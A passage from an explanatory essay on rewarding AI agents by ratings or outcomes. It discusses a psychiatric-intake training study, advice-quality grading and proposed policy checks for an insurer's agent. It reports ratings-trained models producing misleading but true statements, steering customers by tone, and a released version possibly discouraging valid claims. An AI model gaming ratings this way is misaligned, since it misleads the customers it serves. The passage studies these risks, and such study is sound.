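Using outcomes only to choose which version to release optimizes the measure less strongly than training on outcomes does, but some risk remains. If one version in 20 discouraged valid claims, ten candidates would have about a 40% chance of including at least one such version, and that version might score best and be released.

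The best test of expert-graded rewards comes from psychiatry. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a patient's first interview. During training, a language model played the patients, and an AI grader scored each interview against a clinical rubric. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients in 120 text interviews, half with the trained model and half with the original. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The trained model scored higher in 77% of the 60 matched pairs, and the graders approved of its list of possible diagnoses in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the original.

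The psychiatrists who played patients noticed less of a difference on a general questionnaire. They gave the trained model 3.01 out of 5 and the original 2.79, a gap that could be chance, although the trained model did score better on a checklist of good communication. An agent can evidently improve a great deal by expert standards without a clear rise in satisfaction. The trained model also sent a median of 60 messages per interview, compared with 8 for the original. A real patient might give up during an interview that long, even if psychiatrists in a study will sit through it.

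Training raised the AI grader's score by 0.34 with simulated patients but by 0.21 when psychiatrists played the same cases, so the simulation overstated the benefit. It was also a poor guide to which cases had improved most. In 256 simulated cases designed to be difficult, the trained model failed to direct a patient in acute danger to urgent care 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5%. The study did not measure whether anyone's health improved, and better-graded notes brought no clear improvement in the Kenyan trial.

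*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), by the four researchers who proposed the well-being mode, applies expert-style grading to life advice. Its models were trained on the average of five ratings of advice quality, which counted harm and padding against a reply.

Customer ratings could still improve an agent's manner. An insurer could adapt Han and colleagues' idea of counting predicted hearts only for helpful answers. It could check each answer against the policy and use ratings only to choose among those that pass. An agent that wrongly told a customer "You are covered" would then get no credit for saying it warmly.

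The check would have to catch more than false statements. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues found that training on ratings also made true but misleading statements more common and more harmful. Tone can also steer customers, as it did when Salvi's chatbots described the unsponsored books flatly. Ratings for tone are therefore safest where the customer has no decision left to make, such as in a message saying a replacement card is on its way.
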